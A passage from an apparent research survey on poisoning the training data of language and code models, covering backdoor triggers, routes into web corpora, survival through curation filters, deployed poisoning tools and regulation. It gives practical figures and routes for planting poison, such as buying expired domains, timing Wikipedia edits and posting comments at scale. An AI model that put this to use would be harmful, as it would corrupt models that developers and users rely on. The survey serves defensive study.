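CodeBreaker's success against GPT-4 now looks dated. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) generated 150 insecure samples using CodeBreaker's method and showed them to newer models.

| Reviewer | Catch rate when asked for any weakness | Catch rate when told which weakness to look for |
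|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7% | 100.0% |

This helps a developer who wants to recheck old data, but it is weaker evidence about new attacks, because the poison in this table was written to fool GPT-4. The same researchers had GPT-5 write insecure code that got past GPT-5. The table also gives no false-positive rates, which were GPT-4's other problem, because all 150 samples were insecure.

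The 2026 work mainly presents CodeScan, which checks a trained model for poisoning. The defender names a weakness and supplies 20 unfinished programs that a clean model would complete with secure code. CodeScan adds one candidate token after another to these programs and looks for a structure that recurs in the completions. A language model then checks whether that structure contains the weakness. In the main comparison, CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and 2 of the 27 clean ones.

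CodeScan, unlike most of the data detectors, was also tested against attackers who knew how it worked. Yan and colleagues first varied the amount of poison and found no level at which the attack worked but the scan failed. They then taught a model three forms of the same weakness. CodeScan found two, which is enough to reject the model, and missed the third, which appeared among the top five suggestions for only 2 of 20 programs. CodeScan also recovered the code that had fooled GPT-5. These tests covered one model family, and the first two covered a single weakness, but they support the idea that this poison is hard to hide without weakening the attack.

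The scan has an advantage over a data filter because an attacker can disguise or break up the material in the training set, but the model must eventually write insecure code that works. However, the defender has to guess which weakness to scan for. CodeBreaker catalogued rules for 247 weaknesses, and the experiments allowed up to six hours for each scan. Checking a clean model for all of them could take about two months of machine time, though several machines could share the work.

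### Running the code and paying for it

Schuster and colleagues did not care whether their poisoned files worked, since training never runs them, and they thought defenders had "no effective way" to test whether the files worked. A filter that required every file to run might have stopped these files, but it would also have rejected a lot of legitimate code, because a single file often needs the rest of its project, the right libraries and some input to run.

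Running the code would help less against CodeBreaker, whose samples still work. Insecure code usually passes ordinary tests because it works correctly in normal use. To find the weakness, a test has to simulate an attack, for instance by presenting a forged certificate and checking that the program refuses the connection. Such a test would make disguising the code less useful, since a program that accepts the forgery fails however it is written. But someone has to write a test for each weakness and build a safe environment for running thousands of unrelated programs. None of the three attack teams measured such a filter, so its catch rate and the resources it would need at corpus scale remain unknown.

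Language-model review is the closest substitute with a known price. In the CodeScan experiments, GPT-5 mini cost between about $0.26 and $1.48 per million tokens. Assuming four bytes to a token, reading the 8 gigabytes of Python collected for CodeBreaker once would cost roughly $500 to $3,000, which is trivial for a company that trains models. A 3-terabyte corpus would cost about $200,000 to $1.1 million. Speed also matters, since the line-by-line perplexity detector handled 88 samples a minute, and 1,000 copies of it would take about eight days to process a billion samples.

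Losing clean code may be a bigger drawback of filtering than the computing it requires. Semgrep wrongly flagged 7.6% of Improta's dataset when it contained no poison. The same rate on CodeBreaker's million or so files would remove about 82,000 of them. A security scanner will tend to make mistakes on code that handles passwords, connections and user input, and the model needs good examples of this code. CodeBreaker was less effective in one test where the clean data contained many files with the same trigger, and its designers thought the clean files had diluted the poison. A filter that removed such files could make the remaining poison more effective.

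Checking behaviour also only helps when the attacker wants something a test can flag as bad. Aghakhani and colleagues give the example of a cloud company that poisons a model to recommend its own libraries over a competitor's. The recommended code could be secure and work perfectly.

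## Quality filters and web-scale pretraining

Filters for pretraining text have to judge billions of web pages only by how they read, because a page, unlike a program, has no behaviour to test. How good the filters need to be depends on how much poisoned text an attacker has to get past them. A filter that misses half of the poisoned documents may still be useful if an attack requires one document in every thousand, but missing half is a serious failure if the attack requires only a few hundred documents in total.

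### How little poison is enough

In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. One token in a thousand came from an attacker who knew nothing about the models' design or their later training. The researchers then turned the models into chatbots through instruction tuning and preference training, and checked whether the poison still had an effect.

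Three of the four attacks used a trigger. One made the model produce gibberish, another made it repeat its prompt, which could expose confidential instructions, and the third was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack had no trigger and was meant to give the model a false belief or a preference for one product over another.

The gibberish attack survived the later training best. Poisoned models responded with gibberish to up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and without the trigger their output looked no different from a clean model's. The prompt-repeating and belief attacks also persisted. The harmful-request attack did not make the chatbots measurably less safe, although the trigger often made them answer with nonsense. In the 2025 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest that this attack needs more poisoned examples, because the models saw too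 few to learn to hold a coherent conversation.

The gibberish attack still had a clear effect when the researchers reduced the poisoned text to 0.001% of the training data. In a corpus of 11 trillion tokens, that is 110 million tokens, which is a lot of text for one attacker to place. If attacks always needed a fixed share of the data, they would become harder as corpora grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the gibberish attack does not become harder as models and their training sets grow. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones more text, as developers do. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked about equally well at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents supplied 0.0035%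 of the training tokens for the smallest standard model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

The same pattern appeared with a trigger that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a chatbot to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to that attack.

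Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and did not check whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the training that produces a chatbot. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. So 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in a model fresh from pretraining, but it may take more for a backdoor to last into a finished product.

### Why clean text does not dilute a trigger

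A simplified example shows why the amount of clean text matters so little. A language model learns, roughly, how often one piece of text follows another. Suppose the trigger appears only in 250 poisoned documents, and gibberish follows it 100% of the time. Adding a billion clean documents would not change that percentage, because none of them contains the trigger.

Now suppose the attacker wants the model to prefer one car maker to another, and 10,000 web pages already argue the opposite. The attacker's 250 documents are then 250 / (250 + 10,000), or 2.4%, of what the model reads on the question. Here the clean text counteracts the attack, so the attacker's share of the text on the question matters. This arithmetic explains why there is so little clean text to counteract a rare trigger. But it treats the model as a table of frequencies, which a neural network is not, and it cannot explain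 why 100 documents were too few.

Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of it that was instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list contained a trigger. A model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists without the trigger, written by an ordinary copy, the model gave German answers to 72% of test questions that contained the trigger and to none that lacked it.

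Their explanation is that when every example contains both the task and the trigger, the model has no reason to connect the odd behaviour with the trigger. Clean examples of the same task provide the contrast. Unrelated instruction data weakened the effect, and the experiments all used fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much this happens in pretraining. The effect is still a problem for a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a small model on that batch alone. The small model may behave normally, but the batch may still plant a backdoor when combined with the rest of the data.

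An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to compete with all the clean text. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured the relative rise Δ in perplexity on clean text. The damage roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where C and a varied with the model's size and the length of training. The researchers also proved that a should be 2 if the training loss varies smoothly with ε and the clean model sits at the minimum of its loss. Near a minimum, moving a small distance ε raises the loss by only about ε², so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they think may be due to rare but informative examples in the data. Either way, the damage depends on the share of poison. The same is true of the poison in the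 Phantom Transfer experiment.

### How an outsider gets into the corpus

All these researchers put the poison directly into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could get it there.

Their first route is to buy expired domains that appear in datasets of image addresses. For each of ten datasets, the researchers estimated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images for no more than $60 a year. One dataset was vulnerable on the day of its release because some of the domains had expired during the nearly a year it took to collect.

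Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test whether a small amount of poisoned data matters, they replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of a 400-million-image dataset and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They looked for signs that anyone had already exploited expired domains this way and found none.

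The second route goes through Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. If the snapshot process copies an article while it contains a bad edit, the edit stays in that snapshot even after volunteers revert it. The order and pace of the copying were predictable, and the researchers estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. They made no edits themselves and expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

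Carlini and colleagues proposed protecting image lists by publishing a cryptographic hash of every image, a fingerprint computed from its exact contents. The downloader discards any image that no longer matches its hash. Six of the ten datasets adopted this. Knowing how the defence works doesn't help an attacker, because nobody has a practical way to make a different image with the same hash. The defender also doesn't need to know what poisoned images look like.

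Keeping only images that match their original fingerprints discards a lot of data. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million still matched. Websites resize and re-encode images for innocent reasons, and this breaks the match. A fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can fool it.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in a random order, or holding back each snapshot while moderators correct it. Moderators would catch 90% of the edits they eventually revert if they had a day to act, compared with 50% if they had five minutes. Kerckhoffs's principle allows the random order to be kept secret because it is trivial to replace. Neither measure stops an edit that moderators do not recognise as bad.

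These defences need a trustworthy original or trustworthy moderators. Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, has neither. It supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train the open Olmo 3 models, and all the documents in DCLM and FineWeb. Wikipedia accounts for 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. For most pretraining text, then, the developer still depends on filters based on the page's content.

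### What survives curation

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Victoria Graf and colleagues, introduces HALFLIFE, a way to estimate how often text placed on other people's web pages reaches a training corpus. It multiplies three probabilities: that a page accepts text from outsiders, that the text remains after extraction, and that the page then passes the filters.

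Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with poison in stored copies of the pages, so nothing appeared on a live site. The extraction software kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed Dolma 3's general rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier, which leaves 5.5%. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because each comment sat on a different page. The result is

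0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At this rate, an attacker would have to post about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated posting.

The estimate could be too high or too low. An attacker can see which pages have comment sections, and by targeting only those would need to post about 6,300 comments. But only 23% of the pages with comments accepted posts from people without an account. If only those pages count as open to outsiders, the 190,000 rises to about 820,000. The simulation also left out moderators and spam filters, which would remove some comments before a crawler arrived. It covered only one pipeline, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that text from one poisoning tool already in use on the web survived at rates from 0.1% to 50.8%, depending on the pipeline.

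The filters removed 94.5% of the pages whose extracted text contained poison and 92.8% of the pages with ordinary comments. Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rates, so removing the same share of pages at random would have caught about as much poison. The pipeline evaluates whole pages, and a comment of about 40 words seldom changes whether a page is kept.

This probably also explains a surprising result from their test of an adaptive attacker. They let the language model GPT-4.1 see which of its comments had passed the filters and revise them over several rounds, and survival did not rise significantly. Feedback had helped Lowd and Meek's spammers a great deal, but a spammer writes the whole message, while someone who writes one comment controls little of what the filter reads. The test varied only the wording, so it does not show what an attacker could gain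 by using the filters to choose where to post.

### What the pipeline does stop

Buying advertisements does not appear to get text into the corpus, even though anyone can pay to appear on thousands of pages. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because the crawler saves a page before its advertisements load. When they loaded pages fully, most advertisements sat in separate frames that the extraction software could not read, and none of the remaining text came from an advertiser. This protection comes from how crawlers and browsers work, not from a filter. As long as that doesn't change, it holds even against an attacker who knows about it.

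Some developers have a language model paraphrase web text before training to improve its quality, and this also removes some poison. Graf and colleagues put four kinds of poison into pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of the documents and repeated instructions in 1.0%. In the harmful-request poison, the harmful answer survived in 70% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%, and there is no backdoor without the trigger. Paraphrasing is less likely to remove ordinary opinions than strings that make no sense, and claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents.

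### Why 250 documents and 0.13% do not simply combine

The 250-document figure comes from an attack that teaches a model to produce gibberish after a trigger, while the 0.13% figure comes from readable questions and answers, most of which would suit a different kind of attack. Graf and colleagues did not measure how often gibberish gets through the ordinary filters. Zhang and colleagues expected, without testing it, that perplexity filters would catch some of the gibberish, that toxicity filters would catch some of the harmful-request poison, and that claims and repeated prompts would probably pass.

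The documents also differ in length. Those in the experiments by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so a set of 250 totaled 420,000. A set of 250 comments at 37.5 words each comes to roughly 12,500 tokens.

Graf and colleagues measured how readable claims affect a model. They pretrained models on Dolma 3 text mixed with claims that favoured one of two competing companies, then instruction-tuned them on unpoisoned data. They scored each model by how often it assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%. The table gives the change from a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

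| Model size (parameters) | 0.001% poison, before tuning | 0.001% poison, after tuning | 0.1% poison, before tuning | 0.1% poison, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The larger models read more text, so the same share of poison meant more poisoned tokens. At 0.001%, the smallest model read about 26,000 and the largest about 520,000. The 709-million-parameter model read about 284,000 poisoned tokens at that share and shifted by 11.1 points, while the 65-million-parameter model read about 260,000 at ten times the share and shifted by 9.5. So before instruction tuning, the effect of even these claims seems to depend more on the number of poisoned tokens than on their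 share of the data.

That does not fit the simple view that clean text counteracts a claim. Perhaps the web contains few direct comparisons of these companies, so the training data included little that contradicted the claim. The comparison between models is also only suggestive, because they differed in size. A claim that thousands of pages contradict, such as a false statement about a common medicine, should be harder to instill in a model.

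An attacker who needs more tokens must also try more pages. Supplying 520,000 tokens would take around 10,000 surviving comments, and at a survival rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages instead of 190,000. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 520,000 tokens produced a shift of 11 points, which instruction tuning then cut to about 2. With 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a shift of 2 points is hard to distinguish from no shift.

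Instruction tuning may not always remove so much. Zhang and colleagues found that false beliefs and product preferences persisted through both instruction tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with 0.1% poison. Their poison imitated conversations with a chatbot, which may have helped it persist, though they also used different data for the later training. When Graf and colleagues removed every sign of a conversation from their poison, it worked as well as the other versions before tuning, but it had no remaining effect on the 1.3-billion-parameter model afterwards. Versions with visible speakers or question-and-answer labels kept a shift of 2 to 3 points. A developer can easily filter out imitation chats, so the attacker may have to choose between poison that survives tuning and poison that is hard to filter, though differences this small are weak evidence.

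Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software could separate comments from the main text, so that developers could drop them or filter them more strictly. Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare successive crawls and treat newly added user text as suspect. These measures rely on where the text came from, which an attacker cannot change by writing better. Graf and colleagues have not tested them, and all would lose some honest comments. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so a stricter default there could also close many of them to automated posting.

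### Poison that a quality classifier catches

Ordinary filters do catch some sophisticated attacks. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for the owner of a dataset to prove that someone has trained a model on it. The owner plants poison that teaches the model a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the data. An optimisation procedure searches for text that changes the model's parameters in the same direction as training on the secret itself would. Poison making up less than 0.005% of the tokens was enough for the owner to identify a poisoned model with a false-alarm probability below 10⁻⁵⁵.

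A search of the corpus for the secret would find nothing, and Souly and colleagues cite this work as a reason defenders cannot rely on filtering alone. But the optimised text was incoherent, and a public quality classifier that Bouaziz and colleagues ran over it rated every poisoned sample as low quality. They concluded that this classifier or a perplexity filter could easily remove the poison.

They had not tried to make the poison hard to detect, so the 100% catch rate applies only to an attacker who ignores the filter. They also gave no false-positive rate for the classifier. It is an open question whether fluent text could have the same effect, since the optimisation could use any sequence of tokens and requiring readable English would leave far fewer options. The attack also assumes that the owner knows the model's tokenizer. A version adapted to the filter might succeed, or it might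 lose most of its strength, as some of the disguised attacks on TraceGuard did.

### The price of publishing the filters

Graf and colleagues could measure survival through filtering because Dolma 3's sources and filters are public. An attacker could test an attack on them in the same way, but the results would be a poor guide to a company's private pipeline because pipelines differ so much in what they let through.

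So far, having the filters has given attackers only a small measured advantage, at least for comments. Using the filters' verdicts to reword comments did not significantly improve their survival. Publishing the data sources has helped attackers more. The $60 attack works because anyone can read the list of image addresses, and the Wikipedia attack works because anyone can work out when the snapshot process will reach an article. In both cases, Carlini and colleagues found a remedy that left the data public. A project that kept its pipeline secret would also lose the scrutiny of the outside researchers who discovered that its filters treat planted comments and real ones alike.

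The risk is greater for models trained in languages with less text online. The same number of malicious posts makes up a larger share of the web text in those languages, and multilingual datasets rely more heavily on Wikipedia. Of the 35 non-English Wikipedia editions that Carlini and colleagues examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and in the most exposed edition an attacker could have poisoned an estimated 25.3% of the articles.

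## Deployed poisoning tools against public curation pipelines

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the poison themselves and kept it off the live web. Since January 2025, several programmers have released tools that deliberately feed crawlers bad text and code, and they openly state their aims. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, by a team at CISPA, a German centre for security research, followed the output of three such tools from their websites into a public web archive and through four curation pipelines.

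### Who runs the tools and what they want

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates new poisoned text and code for every request. Its developer runs it centrally, and supportive website owners forward AI crawlers' requests to it. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, relays an insider's claim that the project's members work for major American AI companies. On their website, they call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and write that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The insider thought regulation could no longer stop the technology because it had already spread around the world.

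The project seems to depend on very few people. Its developer opened a Reddit forum for it in February 2026 and by June had written more than half of the posts there.

A crawler trap, or tarpit, mainly wastes a crawler's time and bandwidth by answering it with generated pages that link to more generated pages. A programmer who goes by Aaron B released the best-known one, Nepenthes, in January 2025. Its pages are meaningless but made of normal-looking phrases, because it generates text with a Markov chain, which picks each word based on what followed the previous words in a sample of real writing.

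In 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, Aaron B says the tool was released partly out of rage at the concentration of wealth and power, and argues that "we have to start causing real pain to those above". The tool's website suggests using it to hide a site's real pages among false ones or to waste AI companies' resources.

Gergely Nagy built another trap, Iocaine, after AI crawlers took up nearly all of his server's bandwidth. According to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, he said it immediately cut bot traffic by about 94%, and he was keener than Aaron B to poison the models as well.

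Poison Fountain and the traps have different aims, so a filter that removes all their output defeats Poison Fountain but not necessarily the traps. The CISPA team ran a crawler against its own copy of Iocaine and against an ordinary site with pages of similar size. The crawl of the ordinary site ended after 395 requests. In the trap, the crawler still had 5,053 addresses waiting when the researchers stopped it at 1,500 requests. Some crawlers may recognise traps, and United Nations University mentions a report that OpenAI's crawler escaped from Nepenthes.

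Other groups are also trying to influence models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that an audit of Common Crawl found material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes coordinated groups that once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can draw on pages fetched when the user asks, so groups can manipulate it without affecting training data.

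### What Poison Fountain serves

Reddit users who discuss these tools disagree about whether they work. Among 43 threads with testable claims, the CISPA team counted 11 in which someone asserted that the tools' output gets past training data filters and 16 in which someone expected the filters to remove it.

The researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. They set aside 29 that were mixed or unreadable, which left 1,003 pieces of code and 968 of text. Three of the researchers then checked a random sample of 322 by hand. They called a document defective if it used a function or library that does not exist, misused a real one, stated a false fact or contained broken logic.

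The checkers judged 219 of the 322 documents (68.0%) defective by majority vote. The rate was 66.5% for code and 69.6% for text. A typical faulty program was valid code with the two branches of a condition swapped, and a typical faulty text was a fluent sports report about a team that doesn't exist. The checkers' agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the faults were fairly clear to a careful reader. The audit covered only Poison Fountain's documents, so there is no comparable rate for ordinary code.

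### Code that passes like any other

The team ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters behind StarCoder2, a family of open code models. These filters drop near-duplicates, automatically generated files, markup, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. They kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from 104 GitHub repositories and 95.3% of code from The Stack, a curated public collection.

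Of the audited code that survived filtering, 65.2% was defective, nearly the same share as before, so the small gap does not come from the filters detecting faults. The pipeline checks what a file looks like, and Poison Fountain's files look right, with 99.7% having valid syntax.

Simple content checks would not have helped much either. A filter could reject programs that load a library it can't find, but only 3.0% of Poison Fountain's code did that, compared with 10.0% of The Stack's. The filter would therefore remove real code at more than three times the rate of Poison Fountain's code.

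This code can reach a model like StarCoder2 only if someone puts it in a public repository. The researchers assumed that step. At least one other tool already automates it, but they did not measure how many of its uploads remain online.

### Text that fails for the wrong reason

The results for text varied much more. The team reproduced the pipelines of FineWeb, DCLM and the older public corpus C4, and ran ordinary text through them for comparison.

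| Material | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Raw pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Nepenthes pages | 5.6–6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

FineWeb and C4 kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of the raw crawl, partly because only 28.1% of the raw crawl was in English. Among raw pages that passed the language filter, FineWeb kept 33.2% and C4 kept 46.8%. FineWeb therefore removed a larger share of the poison than of other English pages, while C4 removed about the same share of both.

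FineWeb kept only 13.0% of Poison Fountain's text, mostly because of the text's format. Most of it takes the form of technical documentation, and one rule against text cluttered with numbers and symbols accounted for 97.2% of the removals. The same rule removes real documentation even more often. FineWeb kept 1.6% of the poisoned documentation and 0.3% of the real documentation. An attacker who knew this could choose another genre, and a developer who relaxed the rule to recover useful manuals would also let in more poison.

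DCLM's result has a similar explanation. Its 0.1% is a single document, and the pipeline also rejected almost 99% of the documents that FineWeb had accepted. When DCLM's learned quality classifier was applied alone, 42.6% of the poisoned text scored above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. The classifier would have favoured the poison if the earlier rules had let more of it through.

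Poison Fountain's text also scored better than FineWeb's on other measures of quality. A classifier that rates educational value gave it a slightly higher average score, 1.21 against 1.14. Its median perplexity was 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, which means it was more predictable to a language model than real web pages were. A generator can easily produce false statements in fluent prose with a textbook tone.

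### Trap pages and their formatting

Perplexity filters work far better on trap pages. With the page markup removed, only about 1% of Nepenthes pages passed a perplexity filter. With the markup left in, 68.1% of the pages built from old books passed, because markup is highly predictable and made the nonsense look ordinary. But none of the four public pipelines includes a perplexity filter. They rejected most Nepenthes pages at other steps, and they rejected Iocaine pages for containing little except titles and links.

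A third trap, which a blogger had built for his own site, did much better. It also used Markov text, but FineWeb kept 69.1% of its archived pages. To find the reason, the CISPA team copied its page layout and filled it with meaningless text from their own generator. FineWeb kept 91.9% of those pages. When the team then changed one formatting feature at a time, the share FineWeb kept ranged from 91.9% down to zero, though the text was equally meaningless in every version.

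This makes the low figures for Nepenthes and Iocaine poor evidence that the pipelines can filter out traps in general. The tools' developers could change the layout without improving the text. DCLM's classifier rejected every page in the copied layout, but the generator was trained on nineteenth-century scientific prose, and the researchers warn that this result may be specific to that material.

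### Poison with a known effect

Nobody has trained a model on Poison Fountain's output, so its defects might be harmless. For this reason, the CISPA team also tested three published attacks that other researchers had shown to work on models. One planted a backdoor in a film review classifier, TrojanPuzzle targeted code completion, and the third put a backdoor into preference data. The team ran each poisoned document and its clean original through the relevant filters and compared how many of each survived.

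No difference exceeded 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned data passed more often. In the preference data, for example, the attack had replaced brief refusals with fluent answers, and one common quality rule favours longer text. A rare trigger word made the film reviews 3.4 points less likely to pass the individual filters, entirely because of a perplexity filter. The trigger made no difference under the three text pipelines.

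These attackers did not write their poison with web curation in mind, so they got past the filters without needing to know them. The test is a little artificial, since a developer would not normally run film reviews or preference data through a pipeline for web pages. But it is evidence against the idea that ordinary quality filtering removes backdoors as a side effect.

### Language models as fact-checkers

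A filter that judged correctness would have to read and understand each document. The CISPA team gave six language models the same definitions and examples that the human checkers had used. The models' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, compared with 0.92 among the humans on the same scale.

Three of the models judged about the same share of documents defective as the human reviewers did, but disagreed with them about which ones. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 64.6%, close to the humans' 68.0%, yet its agreement with them was only 0.48. Kimi-K2 did best, matching the human answer for 80% of the documents, but calling every document defective would have matched 68%. The models were better at spotting false facts and nonexistent functions than misused functions and broken logic, which required reading the whole document.

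The researchers used a single untuned prompt, and none of the six models was among the strongest available by late 2026. A better model might close much of the gap. GPT-5 mini, for example, was not fooled by insecure code that had fooled GPT-4. But a developer who wants to screen an entire web crawl will still be tempted to use a small, cheap model, and on this evidence such a model would miss many faults. The test also used only Poison Fountain's documents, so it did not measure how often the models would wrongly flag ordinary pages.

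### How much has reached training data

The CISPA team looked in Common Crawl for eight sites that Reddit users had identified as serving generated pages. The six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 contained output from three of them: 495 distinct pages from the Nepenthes site, 55 from the blogger's trap and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers run all three sites themselves. The team also checked one supporter's site that used Poison Fountain and found no record of it in Common Crawl.

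An archived page still has to get into a training corpus, so the team searched FineWeb for poisoned pages. FineWeb's releases ended in mid-2025, after Nepenthes appeared but before Poison Fountain existed. The team searched the part of FineWeb that came from two crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one Nepenthes page. Common Crawl had stored 36 Nepenthes pages in those crawls. The reproduced pipeline had kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages, and at that rate, about one of the 36 would survive. This match is a useful check on the other survival rates, at least for FineWeb, but the team had no access to any company's private pipeline.

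One nonsense page among 443 million is no danger to a model. Although 250 documents can plant a backdoor, those documents all paired the same trigger with the same response. In Poison Fountain's output, every defect that the human checkers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses. Without repetition, a model is unlikely to learn any particular error. The output is closer to the general corruption that Halder and colleagues studied, where the damage depends on the share of bad data, and a few hundred pages are a tiny share. A very large number of such files could perhaps make a model's logic sloppier in general, but no experiment has tested this.

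### New versions and blocked sources

Poison Fountain's output is varied, which probably weakens it but also makes it hard to trace. The researchers looked for distinctive strings to search for elsewhere on the web, but the errors never recurred, and the strings that did were real names and standard phrases from the tool's source material. A detector that looked for made-up names in code wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine names. Removing duplicates doesn't help either, since all 14 archived Poison Fountain documents were different.

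Poison Fountain's developer also announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, about one every two weeks. Each took effect on every participating site at once, with no work for the site owners. The CISPA team sampled the output only in August, so it could not tell whether the updates had made the poison better at passing filters. But they do offset the advantage that Lowd and Meek saw in frequent retraining, because the attacker can now update the poison as often as the defender can rebuild a filter.

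Blocking the source site avoids this race, because a better generator does not change where the text came from. The CISPA researchers suggest that developers watch public forums, where people had disclosed all three of the captured sites. A blocklist built this way would have large gaps. Iocaine's developer runs two sites that no post in the Reddit data mentioned, and Common Crawl had stored 4,353 distinct generated documents from them, 88.5% of the tool output the team found in the archive.

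Supporters of Poison Fountain can also serve its output from sites that otherwise hold good material. Blocking such a site protects the model, but the developer loses the real pages as training data. Some owners would welcome that, since many of them turned to these tools after failing to keep crawlers out.

Crawlers that obey a site's published instructions can still be trapped. Nagy presented his trap as a punishment for crawlers that ignore such instructions, but the instructions on the Nepenthes site exclude crawlers only from its download folders, which leaves the maze open to them.

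### Poisoning as an offence

China has tried to deter data poisoning through enforcement. In April 2026 its internet regulator began a four-month campaign against abuses of AI, the second in two years. The regulator widened the campaign's scope to include data poisoning, as MLex reported in *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026).

The state newspaper *People's Daily*, in *治理“AI污染”要防管结合* (2026), describes a different group from the people behind Poison Fountain. These operators work in a hidden trade, mass-producing false pages and news so that models will absorb them, for instance to make a chatbot recommend a product. The newspaper blames the low cost of such work and the difficulty of checking mixed data from many sources. A fine or a closed account matters more to someone who poisons for profit, since it can wipe out a small margin even if the text evades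 filters.

The published results do not show how much poisoning the campaign stopped. *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China's summary of the first phase, lists action against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, and the removal of nine open-source datasets. It includes poisoning among the targets but gives no separate count of poisoning cases and does not specify what was wrong with the datasets. The second phase concentrated on AI-generated content, and none of the example cases in the agency's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) involves poisoned training data.

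Enforcement also depends on identifying and reaching the culprit, which is harder when the culprit is a pseudonymous programmer in another country. Partly for that reason, the campaign also pressured model developers. DeepSeek, one of China's main developers, responded by adding anomaly detection to its data collection and preprocessing. In its summary, the regulator describes this as progress but gives no catch rate.

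## Poisoned preference data

Developers pay many of the people who label preference data, and can usually identify these annotators more easily than the pseudonymous programmers behind Poison Fountain. A malicious annotator asked to pick the better of two answers can pick the worse one. A filter that looks for bad text does little to catch this, because every pair is supposed to contain a worse answer.

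### From labels to a chatbot

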